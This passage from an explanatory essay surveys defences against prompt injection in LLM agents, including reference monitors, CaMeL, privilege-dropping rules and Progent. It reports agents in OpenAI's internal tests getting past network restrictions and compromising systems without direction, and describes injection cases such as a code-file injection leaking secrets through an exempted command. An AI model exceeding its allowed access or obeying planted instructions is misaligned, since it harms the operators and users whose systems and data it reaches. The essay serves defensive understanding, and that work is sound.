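The theorem also doesn't apply to designs that enforce separation by construction. A system could process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, block attention between the two kinds of text, or leave decisions about tools to software outside the model. Pant and colleagues mention ASIDE as an early example of the architecture they want, because an attacker can't forge its labels. However, models with ASIDE still carry out some instructions in the data, so a design can fall outside the theorem and still be insecure.

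### The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and elsewhere, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Separate software, called a reference monitor, checks every action the model proposes against an explicit policy before the action takes effect. The user, an administrator or the developer sets the policy, and retrieved text can't extend it.

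The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Its evidence is that attackers repeatedly broke similar defences for image classifiers and later for language models, including those that Nasr and colleagues tested. This record is a good reason not to rely on such a defence alone, but it can't show that attackers will always succeed. Heads of Security doesn't settle the question either, because it held up well against one type of attacker but only slowed another.

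The main argument for training and architecture is that they reduce the number of successful attacks, as the recent results for Claude models suggest. They can also help with requests that involve no tools, where a reference monitor has nothing to check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models help and that outside controls can be expensive, slow the system and make it less useful, but it objects to making the model the only barrier. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model may misinterpret what the user has authorised. Its behaviour can also change between runs or when an attacker alters the input, whereas a monitor checks each action separately.

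Rules outside the model have failed too. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents. In one, the coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one network command, so an injection in a code file could use it to leak secrets. In another, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions through a shared service for software packages. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at the AI company Hugging Face, although no outside attacker was directing them.

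The paper attributes the second incident to poor implementation, because the shared service could make requests for the agents that they were not allowed to make themselves. This is reasonable, but people who favour better models could likewise blame past failures on poor training. A stronger argument for outside rules is that people can inspect them and reason about them. If a correctly enforced policy blocks an action, making the policy stricter will never allow that action, whereas retraining a model offers no such assurance.

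The two approaches are compatible. The ASIDE paper suggests combining its method with outside controls, and the position paper supports using models for planning as long as something other than the model authorises the actions. They disagree mainly about how much an operator should rely on the model behaving well.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google and ETH Zurich, applies this idea to agents. A model writes a plan from the user's request before reading any outside text, and ordinary software then carries it out. The software records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before each tool call.

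Suppose a customer asks an assistant to look up the shop's returns address and email a receipt to it. A planted comment can't add a payment to the plan, because the plan already exists. It might still supply a false address, but the software records that the address came from a web page and could ask the customer to confirm it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, no attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded on AgentDojo. The agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL's developers have also shown that it can leak some information indirectly.

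David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't access its payment system, so a model reading the email shouldn't be able to either. With this rule, nobody has to work out whether the email contains an attack. Narisetty and colleagues connect the rule to Biba's integrity model, a classic set of rules for protecting important data from less trustworthy sources.

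The rule can also stop useful work. If the assistant reads a stranger's comment on the kettle page, it can no longer email the customer's receipt without the customer's approval. More detailed labels would help, but a model mixes everything in its prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that software currently has to assume that each output depends on every input. After a few steps, almost everything may carry an untrusted label, so the labels no longer help distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

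Most of the evidence for outside controls comes from fixed attacks, which also made many filters look better than they were. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, with an attack written to get past it. The agent was a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the attack written for it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers call this one small data point from a weak model and a single attack template. The result agrees with AutoDojo's, where Progent and DRIFT held up better than most filters.

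None of these controls checks whether an answer is true. Even with no privileges, the chatbot could read the false refund period on the kettle page and tell the customer "14 days", because this requires no tool call and breaks no permission. Narisetty and colleagues consider only harmful actions, and Barach excludes visible false claims in a CV as a problem of truthfulness. False information can also affect an action that the policy allows. An assistant with permission to add calendar entries could enter the wrong refund deadline without following anyone's instruction.

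### Respecting a boundary and deciding where it goes

The debate about separating content from commands combines two problems. One is deciding which content may direct the model for a particular request, and the other is making the model respect that decision.

SEP, ASIDE and Heads of Security address the first problem, where the test or the application specifies which text is data and the model only has to treat it that way. Researchers can measure progress on this, and the 2026 results are better than the earlier ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes the aim as a model that can learn from untrusted content without letting that content change its goals, permissions or rules for using tools.

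Even a model that did this perfectly would not solve the retailer's delegated refund problem. If the application labels the whole kettle page as data, the assistant can't follow the refund steps, but labelling the page as trusted gives the planted command the same authority as those steps.

Labelling the shop's text and the comments separately would help, but labels can be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most systems trust whatever the user enters, although a user may paste in text that a stranger wrote. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature from a known software maintainer could justify giving a document more freedom, but warns that a signature proves only where the document came from, not that it is safe.

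Shilov and colleagues state that their method doesn't determine which sources to trust or which instructions the user has authorised. Both depend partly on the user's request, so a better architecture alone can't settle them.

The comparison with SQL also fails when a customer asks an assistant to follow the instructions on a web page. The customer wants some of the page's text to act as commands but usually hasn't read it to see which, whereas a programmer who writes a parameterised query has decided in advance that a value such as an order number will never be a command.
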